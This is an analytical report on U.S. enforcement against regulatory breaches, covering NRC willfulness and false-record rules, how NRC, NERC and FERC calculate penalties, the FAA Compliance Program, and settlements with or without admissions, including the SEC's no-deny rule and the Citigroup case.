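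The NRC's definition of willfulness covers "a careless disregard for requirements or a deliberate violation of requirements," as well as falsified information. The agency uses "careless disregard" to mean reckless indifference to whether a requirement exists, what it means or whether it applies. A technician who suspects, but does not know, that a rule requires a test and skips it without checking has shown careless disregard.

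The NRC typically assigns a willful violation at least Level III, however small the underlying lapse. At a power reactor, it also uses severity levels alongside the colors when a violation is willful, which makes a fine possible. How far the NRC raises the level depends on the person's position, training and experience, whether the act was careless or deliberate, its consequences, and any advantage the person or company gained. A minor violation becomes more than minor if the company willfully lets it continue by refusing to correct it within a reasonable time.

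As an exception, the NRC can treat a willful violation as non-cited if the company found it and promptly told the agency, a low-level employee acted alone and without management involvement, poor supervision did not cause it, and the company responded firmly enough to deter other workers. The director of the Office of Enforcement must approve each case. Without this exception, a company that caught an employee breaking the rules would have a strong reason not to report it.

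In 2015 the FAA adopted the approach it now calls its Compliance Program, under which inspectors usually respond to honest mistakes with "compliance actions" such as extra training or a corrected procedure. A compliance action is not a finding that anyone violated a rule. Unlike the voluntary disclosure program, this approach covers mistakes that an inspector discovers, provided the person or company responsible is willing and able to comply. It excludes intentional and reckless conduct.

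In the FAA's disclosure guidance, recklessness means disregard for safety, whereas the NRC's "careless disregard" concerns the rule itself. The technician who skipped a possibly required test would therefore have acted willfully under the NRC's standard. An airline mechanic who did the same might still qualify for a compliance action, as long as the omission did not amount to gross disregard for safety. The NRC's standard covers more people who avoid learning the rules, while the FAA's leaves more room to retrain a confused employee.

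Regulators can rarely observe what someone knew, so they infer it. Training records may show that a supervisor had studied the rule, and an earlier notice may show that the company had been warned about the same problem. An email asking how to make a late test look on time is close to direct proof. The factors the NRC uses to weigh a willful violation also help establish willfulness, since a new technician can claim ignorance more plausibly than an experienced manager, and a financial gain suggests a motive. None of these is conclusive alone, because experienced people make mistakes and most missed maintenance saves money.

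The NRC also distinguishes between knowing the facts and knowing the rule. It will not normally cite a company for failing to report a condition unless the company was actually aware of the condition. But it normally will cite a company that knew the facts and did not realize it had to report them. Ignorance of the duty may help to show that the failure was not willful, but it does not excuse the failure.

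### Why a false record is worse than a missed test

The NRC relies heavily on test records, logs and reports to judge work its inspectors do not see. The draft policy that Wright approved therefore treats even accidental reporting failures as important, and describes the whole regulatory program as dependent on companies acting with integrity and candor.

A false record also weakens deterrence. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a false record that halves the chance of detection halves the expected fine for hiding a breach, so the regulator would have to double the fine to restore deterrence. An inspector who discovers a false signature also has to question every other record that the same person signed.

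The NRC judges a records violation by how serious the underlying problem was, why the failure happened and whether it affected an agency decision, without assuming that the plant was in danger. When a company official has influenced such a decision, the violation is typically Level III if the NRC would probably have decided differently with the right information, and Level IV if it would probably have decided the same way. Willful falsification typically starts at Level III in either case.

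### One missed test, three ways

Suppose a company must test a backup battery by June 1 but tests it on June 22. The battery is sound. The company's own staff notice the missed date and find that someone entered the wrong deadline in the maintenance software.

At a substation, the case passes the preliminary screen because the standard applies and was in force. The regional entity would probably rate the risk minimal, since the delay was short and the battery worked, and close the case as a Compliance Exception. A company in the self-logging program could record the lapse in its next log. At a nuclear plant with an approved corrective action program, the lapse might be minor. If it were more than minor, it would probably be a green finding and end as a non-cited violation. In either regime, the company would correct the lapse and pay no fine.

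A year later, the company misses the test of a second battery for the same reason, having corrected only the first date. This should count against the company, because a proper search would have found the second error. NERC says that a breach similar to an earlier one in conduct or cause can lead to a heavier track or a larger penalty. But Compliance Exceptions do not count directly as compliance history, so the first lapse may matter little unless the regional entity concludes that the company's poor remediation has raised the risk. If the first case had gone through Find, Fix, Track and Report, it would already count as compliance history.

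The NRC considers a second lapse repetitive if the company's response to the first could reasonably have been expected to prevent it. The agency typically looks back two years, or over the period between the last two inspections if that is longer. A repeated green finding can still be non-cited at a power reactor with an approved program. A repeated Level IV violation there normally brings a notice if the NRC finds it, but can remain non-cited if the company does.

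Suppose the technician noticed the missed deadline and recorded a June 1 test that never took place. The battery would be no more dangerous than before, and the nuclear finding could still be green, but the false record would typically be at least a Level III violation. The exception for low-level employees might apply if the technician acted alone and the company quickly told a resident inspector, but not if a supervisor had suggested the false date.

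For the grid, Landry does not list intent among the factors for choosing between the two tracks with fines, and it matters mainly as a reason to increase the penalty. The regional entity can still send a minimal-risk breach to a full Notice of Penalty. It might also raise the risk rating, because it could no longer trust the company's records to show that its other batteries had passed their tests.

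### Where sorting goes wrong

Regulators find it hard to ignore what happened after a breach. Suppose two nuclear plants each leave the same pump broken for a month, and one has an emergency during that month. The NRC will consider fining that plant, while the other will normally receive only a colored finding, although both took the same risk. The opposite error is to treat a breach as harmless because nothing happened. The wind farm with the failing battery cell was lucky that no fault occurred.

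An accident may show that a weakness was more dangerous than anyone had thought, but penalties based on outcomes are a poor deterrent when accidents are rare. If a lapse leads to an accident once in 1,000 times, a regulator that punished only the accidents would need a fine 1,000 times as large to have the same effect as fining every lapse, and few companies could pay it. Regulators in both industries reduce the problem by also considering potential harm, but they must then judge what could have happened.

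A company can also make a large failure look small by reporting it in parts. Entergy's case combined untested relays, a late battery test and a labeling error, which together revealed weaknesses in how the company tracked its maintenance. If Entergy had reported these separately over two years, several might have been judged minimal-risk and handled as Compliance Exceptions, which would have left little trace in the company's history.

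Texas RE therefore asks a company that reports a breach which other facilities the problem affects and how the company chose what else to check. NERC has also introduced standard codes for the causes of breaches, so that staff can recognize the same weakness in different cases. By mid-2025 they had coded 1,800 closed cases, and more than 40% of the causes were either ineffective preventive controls or missing or deficient procedures. However, when staff cite twenty lapses as one violation, they may look like a single mistake. In July 2026 the NRC clarified the word "problem" in its manual to distinguish an underlying issue from a set of violations that staff group together for enforcement.

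A company underrating its own risk is the hardest failure to detect. The company knows its equipment best and usually writes the first account of what could have gone wrong. On the grid, a minimal rating may also save it both a fine and a mark on its record. Regional entities check the rating during validation, and joint reviews by NERC and FERC check a sample of the regional entities' decisions. Both checks can catch a rating that the evidence contradicts, but they are less likely to catch one that looks reasonable because the company left out an unfavorable fact.

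People can also disagree about these ratings in good faith. NRC Commissioner Crowell (2025), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, accepted that staff need discretion because similar violations can occur in different circumstances. But he wanted everyone involved to share an understanding of "very low safety significance" as the agency makes more use of its process for such issues. Without that shared understanding, a plant and its inspectors could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a violation deserves further attention.

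## How penalties are calculated

Once a breach is on an enforcement track that carries a fine, the regulator sets the amount. The NRC works through a short series of questions that normally leads to one of three amounts. The grid's regional entities start from a table and use judgment to adjust the figure. FERC uses a points system when it runs its own investigations.

### The NRC's base amounts

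The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a company up to $372,240 per violation per day. The limit normally rises with inflation every January, but a government shutdown kept statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data needed to calculate the 2026 increase. The Office of Management and Budget therefore directed agencies to cancel the increase, according to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

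For a power reactor, the base penalty for the most severe violations (Level I) is $370,000, which is this maximum rounded down to the nearest $10,000. Base penalties for other licensees are fixed, lower proportions of the reactor amount. Level II violations carry 80% of the Level I penalty, and Level III violations carry 50%.

| Type of licensee | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
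| Power reactors | $370,000 | $296,000 | $185,000 |
| Fuel plants licensed for the most sensitive nuclear material | $185,000 | $148,000 | $92,500 |
| Other fuel plants, mills and spent fuel storage sites | $92,500 | $74,000 | $46,250 |
| Test reactors, industrial radiographers and other large users | $37,000 | $29,600 | $18,500 |
| Research reactors, universities, physicians and other small users | $18,500 | $14,800 | $9,250 |

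The NRC does not update its printed table every year. The NRC's *Enforcement Policy* (2025) page lists revisions with new penalty amounts in 2022, 2023 and 2024 but none in January 2025. The figures above apply the agency's rounding rule to the 2026 maximum, so an actual fine could differ by a few percent. Morgan Lewis notes that a company pays the amount in force when the NRC assesses the penalty, even if the violation happened years earlier.

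The base amounts depend mainly on how much nuclear material a licensee handles and what a release would do to workers and the public, and secondarily on the licensee's ability to pay. The NRC does not want a fine to bankrupt a licensee or leave it unable to operate safely. If it wants the work to stop, it issues an order instead.

### From the base amount to the fine

Under the draft policy that Wright approved, staff take these steps for a violation at Levels I to III:

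1. Look up the base amount for the licensee and the severity level.
2. Check whether the violation was Level I or II, whether it was willful, and whether the company had another escalated action in the past two years or between the last two inspections, whichever period is longer. If none of these applies, skip step 3.
3. Decide whether the company deserves credit for identifying the problem.
4. Decide whether it deserves credit for correcting the problem promptly and comprehensively.
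5. Set the penalty. If staff skipped step 3, the company pays nothing with the correction credit and the base amount without it. Otherwise it pays nothing with both credits, the base amount with one, and twice the base amount with neither.
6. Consider whether the circumstances justify a different figure. Staff can impose a fine even where the earlier steps led to none.

In the earlier backup battery example, if a supervisor at a nuclear plant told the technician to record the false test and the NRC treated this as a willful Level III violation, the base amount would be $185,000.

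Suppose the plant's own audit finds the false entry by comparing the test records with the log of who entered the battery room. The plant tests the battery, tells the NRC, checks every other record the two people signed, and changes how it reviews test results. It gets both credits and normally pays nothing. If an NRC inspector finds the false entry in logs the plant could easily have checked, and the plant then takes the same steps, it loses the identification credit and pays $185,000. If the inspector finds it and the plant tests only that battery, it pays $370,000.

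| Level III violation at a power reactor | Plant finds it and corrects it fully | Inspector finds it and plant corrects it fully | Inspector finds it and plant corrects it poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willful, or after a recent escalated action | No fine | $185,000 | $370,000 |
| Not willful, with no recent escalated action | No fine | No fine | $185,000 |

The bottom row shows a weakness in the formula. A company with a clean record that expects to make a good repair pays nothing whether it finds an honest mistake itself or leaves it for the inspector. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, f is zero, so the NRC's fines give the company no reason to search for mistakes in these cases, although they do reward repair. The company has other reasons to search, since an early find may prevent an accident or keep the violation below Level III.

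### Earning the two credits

A company that finds a problem before it causes an event normally gets the identification credit, even if it missed earlier chances to find it. If an event revealed the problem, NRC staff ask how easy the problem was to discover, whether the company was looking for it, and how hard the company worked to find the cause. A failure during a routine test therefore counts in the company's favor. Even when an inspector finds the problem, the company can get the credit if it could not reasonably have found the problem sooner. It will probably not get credit if an inspector walking through the plant sees a valve in the wrong position. The company has to make its case for the credit, because the NRC will not investigate whether it deserves it.

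The NRC measures promptness for the correction credit from the day the company first learned of the problem, whoever found it. Staff examine how the company analyzed the cause and whether it fixed the general weakness or only the specific lapse. A company with several sites must apply the fix wherever the same failure could occur. The draft's test for a comprehensive fix is whether the NRC had to push the company toward it. Staff normally judge this at a conference with the company before they decide on a penalty. A company that improves its plan after informal talks with inspectors can keep the credit, but may lose it if the NRC has to point out substantial gaps at the conference.

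Both credits are all or nothing, so a small difference in how staff judge a repair can cost a reactor operator $185,000. The operator therefore has good reason to dispute the staff's judgment.

### Where the statutory limit interferes

The NRC cannot fine a company more than the statutory limit of $372,240 for one violation on one day. It can therefore charge a reactor operator twice the base amount for a Level III violation, which is $370,000, but not for Level II or Level I, where doubling would give $592,000 and $740,000. A reactor operator that neither found nor fixed a Level I violation would pay at most $2,240 more than one that earned a single credit. Small licensees don't have this problem, because twice their base amounts is still far below the limit.

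The NRC can impose a larger penalty by charging for more than one day of a violation. It may do so if a company knew about a violation of Level III or more serious, had a clear opportunity to correct it, and failed to. Staff calculate the penalty for the first day in the usual way and add an amount for some or all of the other days, after considering the consequences, how long the violation lasted and how far management was to blame. They must consult the commissioners before proposing such a penalty. Thirty days at the maximum daily penalty would come to about $11.2 million.

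Recent fines have been much smaller. Morgan Lewis reports that none of the 12 fines proposed in 2025 was against a reactor licensee, although reactors accounted for 23 of that year's 71 escalated actions. The average fine was just under $17,000, and two of the 12 cases involved willfulness. In 2024 the NRC proposed 14 fines totaling $188,000, or about $13,400 each, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*.

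### The grid's two ratings and its adjustments

Regional entities calculate penalties under NERC's Sanction Guidelines. A 2021 revision aimed to show more clearly how they do this, according to *Considerations in Applying Credit in Penalty Assessments for an Entity's Cooperation* (2022), an article by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional entities.

Two ratings set the range for the base penalty. Each requirement has a Violation Risk Factor of lower, medium or high, which reflects how much harm a breach could do to the grid. The Violation Severity Level reflects how far the company fell short of the requirement, in four steps from lower to severe.

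Two breaches by FirstEnergy, a group of utilities in the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, had different severity levels even though both requirements had a high risk factor. In 2016 the company reported that 154 of its 38,168 relays were overdue for testing or had no test records. It had put 46 of them in a maintenance program with longer intervals, and the other 108 were missing from its database. In 2017 it reported that, for 441 of its 715 batteries, it had compared each cell with the average of its neighbors when the standard called for the battery's own baseline. The relay breach affected 0.4% of the relays and had the lowest severity level, while the battery breach affected 62% of the batteries and had the highest.

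The regional entity separately assesses the danger in the particular case, which neither rating measures. ReliabilityFirst rated the risk of both breaches as moderate. Many of the untested relays were self-monitoring or had backups, and when FirstEnergy applied the correct battery test, it found no more batteries that needed replacing.

The regional entity then adjusts the penalty under the guidelines. Earlier breaches, concealment and intent can raise it, while a self-report, voluntary correction and a good compliance program can lower it. ReliabilityFirst points out that cooperation can raise or lower the penalty, so a company that obstructs an investigation may pay more than one that does only what the rules require.

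FirstEnergy paid a single penalty of $75,000 for the two breaches, according to NERC. It received credit for its compliance program, its prompt reports and its cooperation, which included several meetings at ReliabilityFirst's offices, but its compliance history counted against it. ReliabilityFirst did not quantify any of these factors, so another utility could not use the case to estimate how much a self-report would reduce its own penalty. This weakens the incentive to report, because a company needs some idea of r to compare it with pf. The advantage of this method over the NRC's is that the regional entity can give partial credit, as it did here for the self-reports.

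The statutory maximum for grid breaches is about $1.58 million per violation per day, more than four times the NRC's. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act also requires a penalty to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the breach and to take account of the company's efforts to remedy it promptly.

### FERC's points and multipliers

FERC uses its own Penalty Guidelines, rather than the Sanction Guidelines, for its own investigations. It adopted them in 2010 and modeled them on the guidelines that federal judges use to sentence organizations. Staff assign points to a violation based on its type and the harm it caused, such as how much power customers lost, and use a table to convert the total to dollars. The base penalty is the largest of that figure, the company's gain, and the loss to others.

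A separate culpability score determines the range of multipliers for the base penalty. Every company starts with five points. Staff add points if senior managers took part, if the company had earlier violations or disobeyed an order, or if it obstructed the investigation. They subtract points for having an effective compliance program, self-reporting, cooperating and accepting responsibility.

| Culpability score | Multiplier | Penalty on a $1 million base |
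|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0.05 to 0.2 | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| 5 | 1 to 2 | $1 million to $2 million |
| 10 or more | 2 to 4 | $2 million to $4 million |

A company's conduct can thus change the penalty by a factor of up to 80. If FERC applies the guidelines, a company with the best conduct still pays at least 5% of the base penalty, whereas two credits at the NRC normally remove the whole fine.

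### Taking away the gain

A company that gains more from a breach than it pays in penalties is better off for breaking the rule. The EPA can therefore recover the gain even when it waives the rest of a penalty, and FERC can order a company to give up unjust profits on top of the penalty. The NRC's standard formula leaves out the gain, but the agency has special rules for cases where the motive is likely to be financial.

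If a company willfully works without the required NRC license and there is any sign it did so for economic gain, the agency can fine it regardless of the usual steps, normally up to three times the base amount. Because proper disposal is expensive and a company may be tempted to dump a radioactive source, the NRC sets penalties for lost and abandoned sources at about three times the cost of disposal. If the company has not recovered the material in time, the agency normally charges this amount or the ordinary base penalty, whichever is higher, and usually gives no credit for corrective action.

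Suppose a company can save $20,000 by dumping the source instead of paying for disposal. If the fine is $60,000, dumping is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below one in three. A fine of $20,000 would leave dumping profitable on average unless detection were certain, so taking back the gain is only a minimum. To deter a company that considers only profit, the fine has to be at least the gain divided by the chance of detection, which is five times the gain if the chance is 20%.

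### Two large penalties

In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million settlement with a utility over 127 breaches of cybersecurity standards, by far its largest penalty at the time. The regional entities rated 13 of the breaches serious, 62 moderate and 52 minimal. They judged that together the breaches posed a serious risk, because many had lasted a long time and the company had repeatedly failed to put protections in place. They also blamed management's lack of engagement. The penalty averaged about $79,000 per breach, close to what FirstEnergy paid for two breaches, so the total was high largely because there were so many. The 52 minimal-risk breaches might have brought no fine on their own, but the regional entities treated them as part of a larger failure.

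The FAA proposed penalties of about $3.1 million against Boeing in September 2025. It alleged hundreds of quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024 at Boeing's 737 factory and at a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. The agency also said Boeing had presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who checked aircraft on the agency's behalf to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule, even though the colleague had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The agency said it had used its maximum legal authority. The proposed penalty equaled roughly 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue, which was about $66.5 billion.

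### Do fixed caps deter large companies?

Comparing a fine with revenue can be misleading. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company of any size compares the expected fine with what it would gain from the breach. If skipping a test saves $5,000, an expected fine of $10,000 should deter both a multinational and a small clinic. The NRC's fines are broadly consistent with this view. In July 2025, it proposed fines of $36,000 against Metro Cardiovascular Diagnostics and $9,000 against the aluminum manufacturer Alcoa (NRC, *News Releases*, 2025). Alcoa has revenue of more than $10 billion a year, but the NRC bases its fines on the licensed activity and the company's conduct.

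A fixed cap on fines fails to deter violations when the gain from them grows with the size of the business. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour. A day's output is worth $960,000, more than twice the NRC's maximum fine for one violation on one day. If a violation lets the operator avoid a day's shutdown, it could be profitable even if detection were certain. With a 20% chance of detection, the maximum fine deters only violations that gain the company less than about $74,000. The NRC can deter more than the cap suggests because it can also impose daily penalties and close the plant. Grid regulators cannot close plants, so they depend more on fines. Fixed caps in AI laws create the same problem with large developers.

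One reply is that companies lose far more from repairs and damage to their reputation than from fines. FirstEnergy estimated that its corrective and preventive work would cost $78.8 million, over 1,000 times its penalty. This included $47.3 million to inspect substations and record their equipment, and $29.4 million for a new database to manage device settings. But the estimate also covered work on related standards, and the new systems should be useful for other purposes. A regulated utility can usually ask to recover such investments from its customers, while its shareholders normally bear the fines.

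The prospect of expensive repairs can discourage companies from reporting breaches, just as follow-on liability does. FirstEnergy reported its breaches anyway, perhaps because it took its duties seriously or because it expected an auditor to find them.

The evidence that companies suffer reputational losses after a breach is also weaker than it may seem, at least for environmental breaches. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compares the legal penalties that companies faced with the fall in their market value. If investors had expected customers to leave, market value should have fallen by much more than the penalties. The two were of similar size, so the paper concludes that the losses came mostly from legal penalties. This makes sense for pollution, which mostly harms people other than the company's customers. Companies whose customers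 are at risk may suffer larger reputational losses.

Boeing, for example, paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in compensation for the first quarter of 2024 alone, after a panel blew off one of the airline's 737s that January. That was some 50 times the penalty the FAA later proposed. But those costs followed an accident, and most breaches do not cause one, so a company may expect to avoid such losses if it takes the same risk again. The utility in the 2019 case had even less to lose from a damaged reputation, because NERC withheld its name for security reasons and many electricity customers cannot choose another grid operator.

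Fines can deter without being enormous. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation for willingness to fine, which also influenced mills that had not been fined. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. The study did not test whether higher caps would deter more, and a company with millions to gain might respond differently. But it suggests that regulators should worry about how often they impose fines as well as how large the fines can be. That is a challenge for the NRC, which closes most of its escalated actions without a fine, although its resident inspectors watch reactors far more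 closely than state officials watch paper mills.

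## Settlements and the question of admitting the breach

Companies usually accept penalties through settlements, which spare them and the regulator a hearing. The two sides negotiate the amount, the repairs, and whether the company will admit the breach. An admission can matter more to the company than the fine because it may help people who later sue. Whether the company admits the breach also affects how much the public can learn.

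### Four positions on the grid

A company that settles with a grid regulator can admit the breach, stipulate to the facts, neither admit nor deny the breach, or agree not to contest it. A company that stipulates to the facts accepts an account of what happened without necessarily agreeing that it broke a rule. In a market-rules case, for example, FERC recorded that a power seller, PEF, admitted misreporting about 1,300 sales but neither admitted nor denied that its transactions were violations.

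| Position | What the company accepts | Effect on the penalty | Value to someone who sues later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits | The facts, and that they were a breach | May earn credit for accepting responsibility | High: the admission is evidence against the company |
| Stipulates to the facts | The facts | May earn credit for cooperating | Moderate: the facts are useful, but the company can still argue that it broke no rule |
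| Neither admits nor denies | The penalty and the repairs | May earn credit for settling | Low: the plaintiff has to prove the facts from other evidence |
| Does not contest | That the regulator's finding will stand | May earn credit for settling | Usually low, depending on the court |

None of these positions keeps a breach off the company's record. NERC uses the word "violation" in its filings whether or not the company has admitted one, and the enforcement track determines whether the breach counts as compliance history. FERC (2008) noted that NERC also reviews a penalty whether the company appeals it, agrees not to contest it or settles. A single filing can cover companies that take different positions. In NERC (2021), some companies had admitted their violations and others had not, but all had accepted the penalties and repairs.

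Regional entities have no fixed discount for an admission. SERC gave Entergy credit for one but did not say how much the credit was worth. FERC's Penalty Guidelines, by contrast, subtract one point from a company's culpability score if it avoids a trial-type hearing and another if it accepts responsibility. Going from five points to four lowers the multiplier range from 1–2 to 0.8–1.6, which reduces the penalty by $200,000 to $400,000 when the base penalty is $1 million.

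The City of Niles Light Department, a municipal utility with a peak load of only 68 megawatts, admitted two breaches and paid no penalty. NERC reports that auditors found the breaches in 2018. Three employees had received operating instructions for 20 months without the required training, and the utility had skipped four kinds of battery test for almost three years. ReliabilityFirst chose a settlement over the Find, Fix, Track and Report program to send a message, because the breaches had lasted so long and the utility had not found them itself.

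Bonneville, the federal agency that grid regulators cannot fine, chose not to contest its breaches. It had little to gain from a hearing.

### What an admission does in court

In an American court, a plaintiff can usually use a company's own statements as evidence against it. If the company has admitted a breach to a regulator, the plaintiff may not have to prove, for example, that a relay went untested. The admission does not decide the case, because the company can try to explain it and the plaintiff must still prove that the breach caused the harm. If the company settles without admitting anything, the rules of evidence generally prevent the plaintiff from using the settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid. The company can usually still dispute the facts in another case, since no court has decided them.

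Companies worry most about admitting a breach when it follows an accident. In September 2011 a blackout cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. The Imperial Irrigation District, one of the utilities involved, settled with FERC and NERC in 2014. According to National Law Review, the district stipulated to the facts and had reported two of the violations itself, but it neither admitted nor denied violating other standards. Anyone suing the district would therefore have had an agreed account of the events, but no admission that it had violated those other standards.

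A company can weaken its position before settlement talks begin by conceding a breach in its own report. By NERC's account, when FirstEnergy reported its overdue relays, it told ReliabilityFirst that it "was in violation" of the standard, while Bonneville reported only a "potential noncompliance." FirstEnergy later stipulated, but had it refused to admit the breach, a plaintiff who obtained its report could have used that statement against it. A regulator that wants early reports should therefore let companies describe a suspected breach without conceding one.

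### A $2.7 million penalty without an admission

In February 2018 NERC filed a settlement in which a western utility agreed to pay $2.7 million over two breaches of cybersecurity standards, which it neither admitted nor denied. The notice that NERC (2018) sent to FERC nevertheless describes what happened in detail. A contractor had copied the utility's data to its own network without authorization. Part of the data, including more than 30,000 records about the utility's equipment, was accessible online without a password. Information about the most critical systems remained exposed for 70 days. The utility learned of the exposure only from an outside security researcher.

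WECC judged the risk serious. Three firewalls protected the critical systems, but WECC could not rule out that an attacker had copied the data for later use. Besides the fine, it ordered the utility to tighten its restrictions on reusing old passwords.

The utility had told WECC about the incident informally and filed self-reports when WECC recommended it. WECC counted the self-reports, the utility's compliance program and the absence of earlier breaches of the same standards in the utility's favor. It counted against the utility that it had not at first disclosed every type of data exposed. WECC did not list the lack of an admission as a factor. The case suggests that a utility can protect itself in later lawsuits by not admitting a breach, without paying an obviously higher penalty, although WECC did not explain how it arrived at the $2.7 million.

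### Mediation and confirmatory orders at the NRC

The NRC can offer companies mediation, which it calls alternative dispute resolution. It does so mainly when its investigators suspect a willful violation, including retaliation against an employee who raised a safety concern. These cases often depend on what a manager knew or intended, so both sides risk losing at a hearing.

A neutral mediator helps the NRC and the company negotiate but cannot impose a result. If they agree, they sign an agreement in principle, and the NRC turns its terms into a confirmatory order. The company consents to the order and gives up its right to a hearing. They do not have to agree that a violation occurred, and some orders record their disagreement.

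The company typically promises to do more than fix the original problem. It may retrain managers at all its plants, hire outsiders to survey whether employees feel free to raise concerns, or present the lessons to other companies. In return, the NRC may reduce or waive the fine, and may also agree not to issue a notice of violation. For a reactor operator facing a base penalty of $185,000, the promised work can easily cost more than the fine, but the operator gets a say in what the work will be, ends the dispute and receives less damaging publicity.

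The promises bind the company because they are part of an order. If the company breaks a promise, the NRC can penalize it for violating the order without proving the original violation. To change the terms, the company must show good cause and get an NRC official's written agreement.

Someone still has to check that the company follows the order. In 2017 the NRC suspected that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had not fully carried out a 2009 confirmatory order about protecting employees from retaliation. Mediation between the two led to another confirmatory order. If breaking one order leads to more negotiation, a company may take the next order less seriously.

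Outsiders have little influence over these agreements. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), a federal appeals court upheld the agency's refusal to let the attorney general of Massachusetts intervene to seek stronger measures at the Pilgrim nuclear plant. The court held that the NRC could limit a hearing to whether its order should stand, so someone who thinks a confirmatory order is too weak cannot use a hearing on it to demand a stricter one. This excludes the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted as a protection against regulatory capture.

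### Where companies must accept the facts

American prosecutors often demand a much fuller admission than grid regulators do. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a criminal charge against a company but postpone the case, usually for about three years. The company admits a written statement of facts and agrees that its representatives will not contradict it in public. Prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps the agreement. Otherwise, they can take the case to trial and use the statement as evidence, which makes a conviction much more likely. Boeing accepted such a statement in 2021. Companies accept these terms to avoid a conviction, which could make them lose government contracts.

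The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, long took a position between the two. From 1972, it let companies settle without admitting its allegations, but only if they promised not to deny them publicly. They could still contest the allegations in lawsuits to which the SEC was not a party. The rule prevented companies from paying a penalty and then publicly calling the case baseless. Critics called it a gag rule because it restricted what people could say about a government agency.

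The SEC rescinded the rule on May 18, 2026, while the Supreme Court was deciding whether to hear a challenge to it, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Rescinds Long-Standing Policy on Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions* (2026). The change took effect three days later. Newsfile's *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the SEC's stated reasons were that most federal agencies had no such rule and that it wanted more flexibility in settlements. Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* (2026) notes that the SEC did not address the argument that the rule violated the First Amendment.

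Companies can still settle with the SEC without admitting or denying its allegations, although the SEC can still insist on an admission. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Formally Rescinds ‘No Deny’ Settlement Policy* (2026) reports that the agency will not enforce no-deny promises in earlier settlements or reopen those cases if companies now deny the allegations. A public company can therefore pay a penalty and announce that it did nothing wrong and settled only to avoid the cost of a trial. According to National Law Review, such statements should help companies reassure investors and fend off private lawsuits. But the public will find it harder to tell whether a settled case had merit.

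### Judge Rakoff and the Citigroup settlement

The best-known attack on settlements without admissions came from Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan. In 2011 the SEC asked him to approve a $285 million settlement in which Citigroup neither admitted nor denied the agency's allegations. The SEC alleged that the bank had sold investors a fund of mortgage-related assets without telling them that it had helped choose the assets and was betting against them. The SEC said the bank made about $160 million and the investors lost more than $700 million.

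Rakoff refused to approve the SEC's settlement with Citigroup. He wrote that he could not judge whether it was fair or served the public without any facts that the SEC had proved or the bank had admitted. The SEC wanted him to order Citigroup not to break the law again, and he objected to using a court's power on the basis of allegations alone. He also argued that the public had an interest in knowing what happened in a financial crisis that had hurt so many people, and that investors who sued the bank could not rely on the settlement to prove their case.

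The SEC replied that settling let it return money to investors sooner, and that it would have to try many more cases if it demanded admissions. The same argument applies to safety breaches, because while a company fights a case, it may hesitate to make a broad repair that looks like an admission, and the regulator's engineers spend their time preparing testimony.

A calculation shows when demanding an admission would prevent a settlement. Suppose a regulator has a 70% chance of proving a breach at a hearing and would then collect a $10 million fine. The hearing costs each side $1 million. The company would lose a further $3 million in private lawsuits if it either admitted the breach or lost at the hearing.

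If the company fights, it expects to lose $10.1 million: $7 million in fines, $2.1 million in lawsuits and $1 million in hearing costs. It would therefore pay up to $10.1 million to settle without an admission, or up to $7.1 million to settle with one, because lawsuits after an admission would cost it $3 million. The regulator expects to gain $6 million from a hearing after its own costs, so the two could agree on either kind of settlement. If the lawsuits would instead cost $10 million, the company would expect to lose $15 million by fighting and would pay at most $5 million to settle with an admission. The regulator would expect to gain more from a hearing, so the two would not settle with an admission.

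In general, let q be the regulator's chance of winning, A the cost of the lawsuits that an admission would bring, and C the two sides' combined hearing costs. If both sides care only about money, they can settle with an admission when

(1 − q)A ≤ C

With the regulator's 70% chance of winning and combined costs of $2 million, the limit on A is about $6.7 million. With a 95% chance, the limit is $40 million. A regulator with strong evidence can therefore insist on an admission with little risk of a hearing, because the company expects to lose anyway. In a weaker case, the same demand is more likely to lead to a hearing.

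The calculation also supports the critics on one point. In the example with $3 million of lawsuits, the regulator could collect up to $3 million more by not requiring an admission. The people with claims against the company would bear the cost, although they have no part in the negotiations.

### The appeal and the evidence on repeat offenses

A federal appeals court overturned Rakoff's decision in 2014. It held that a judge should ask whether such a settlement is fair and reasonable, and whether an order against the defendant would harm the public interest. The judge can check that the terms are lawful and clear, that they address the SEC's claims and that the two sides did not collude. But the judge cannot require the SEC to prove its allegations before approving the deal. The court reasoned that trials are mainly about the truth, while consent decrees "are primarily about pragmatism."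 Rakoff approved the settlement two months later.

The court left it to the SEC to decide whether to demand an admission. It did not find that settlements without admissions deter misconduct as well as settlements with them. The SEC had announced in 2013 that it would seek admissions in some cases, but it continued to settle most cases without them.

In 2011, *The New York Times* found at least 51 cases over 15 years, involving 19 Wall Street firms, in which the SEC concluded that a firm had broken antifraud laws it had earlier promised not to break. This is good evidence that the promises did not prevent later offenses, but weak evidence about the effect of admissions, because the count did not compare firms that admitted their offenses with similar firms that did not. Large banks also have thousands of employees and many chances to offend. Weak enforcement could explain the repeat offenses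 as well as the lack of admissions could, and Rakoff had complained that the SEC rarely went back to court to enforce such promises.

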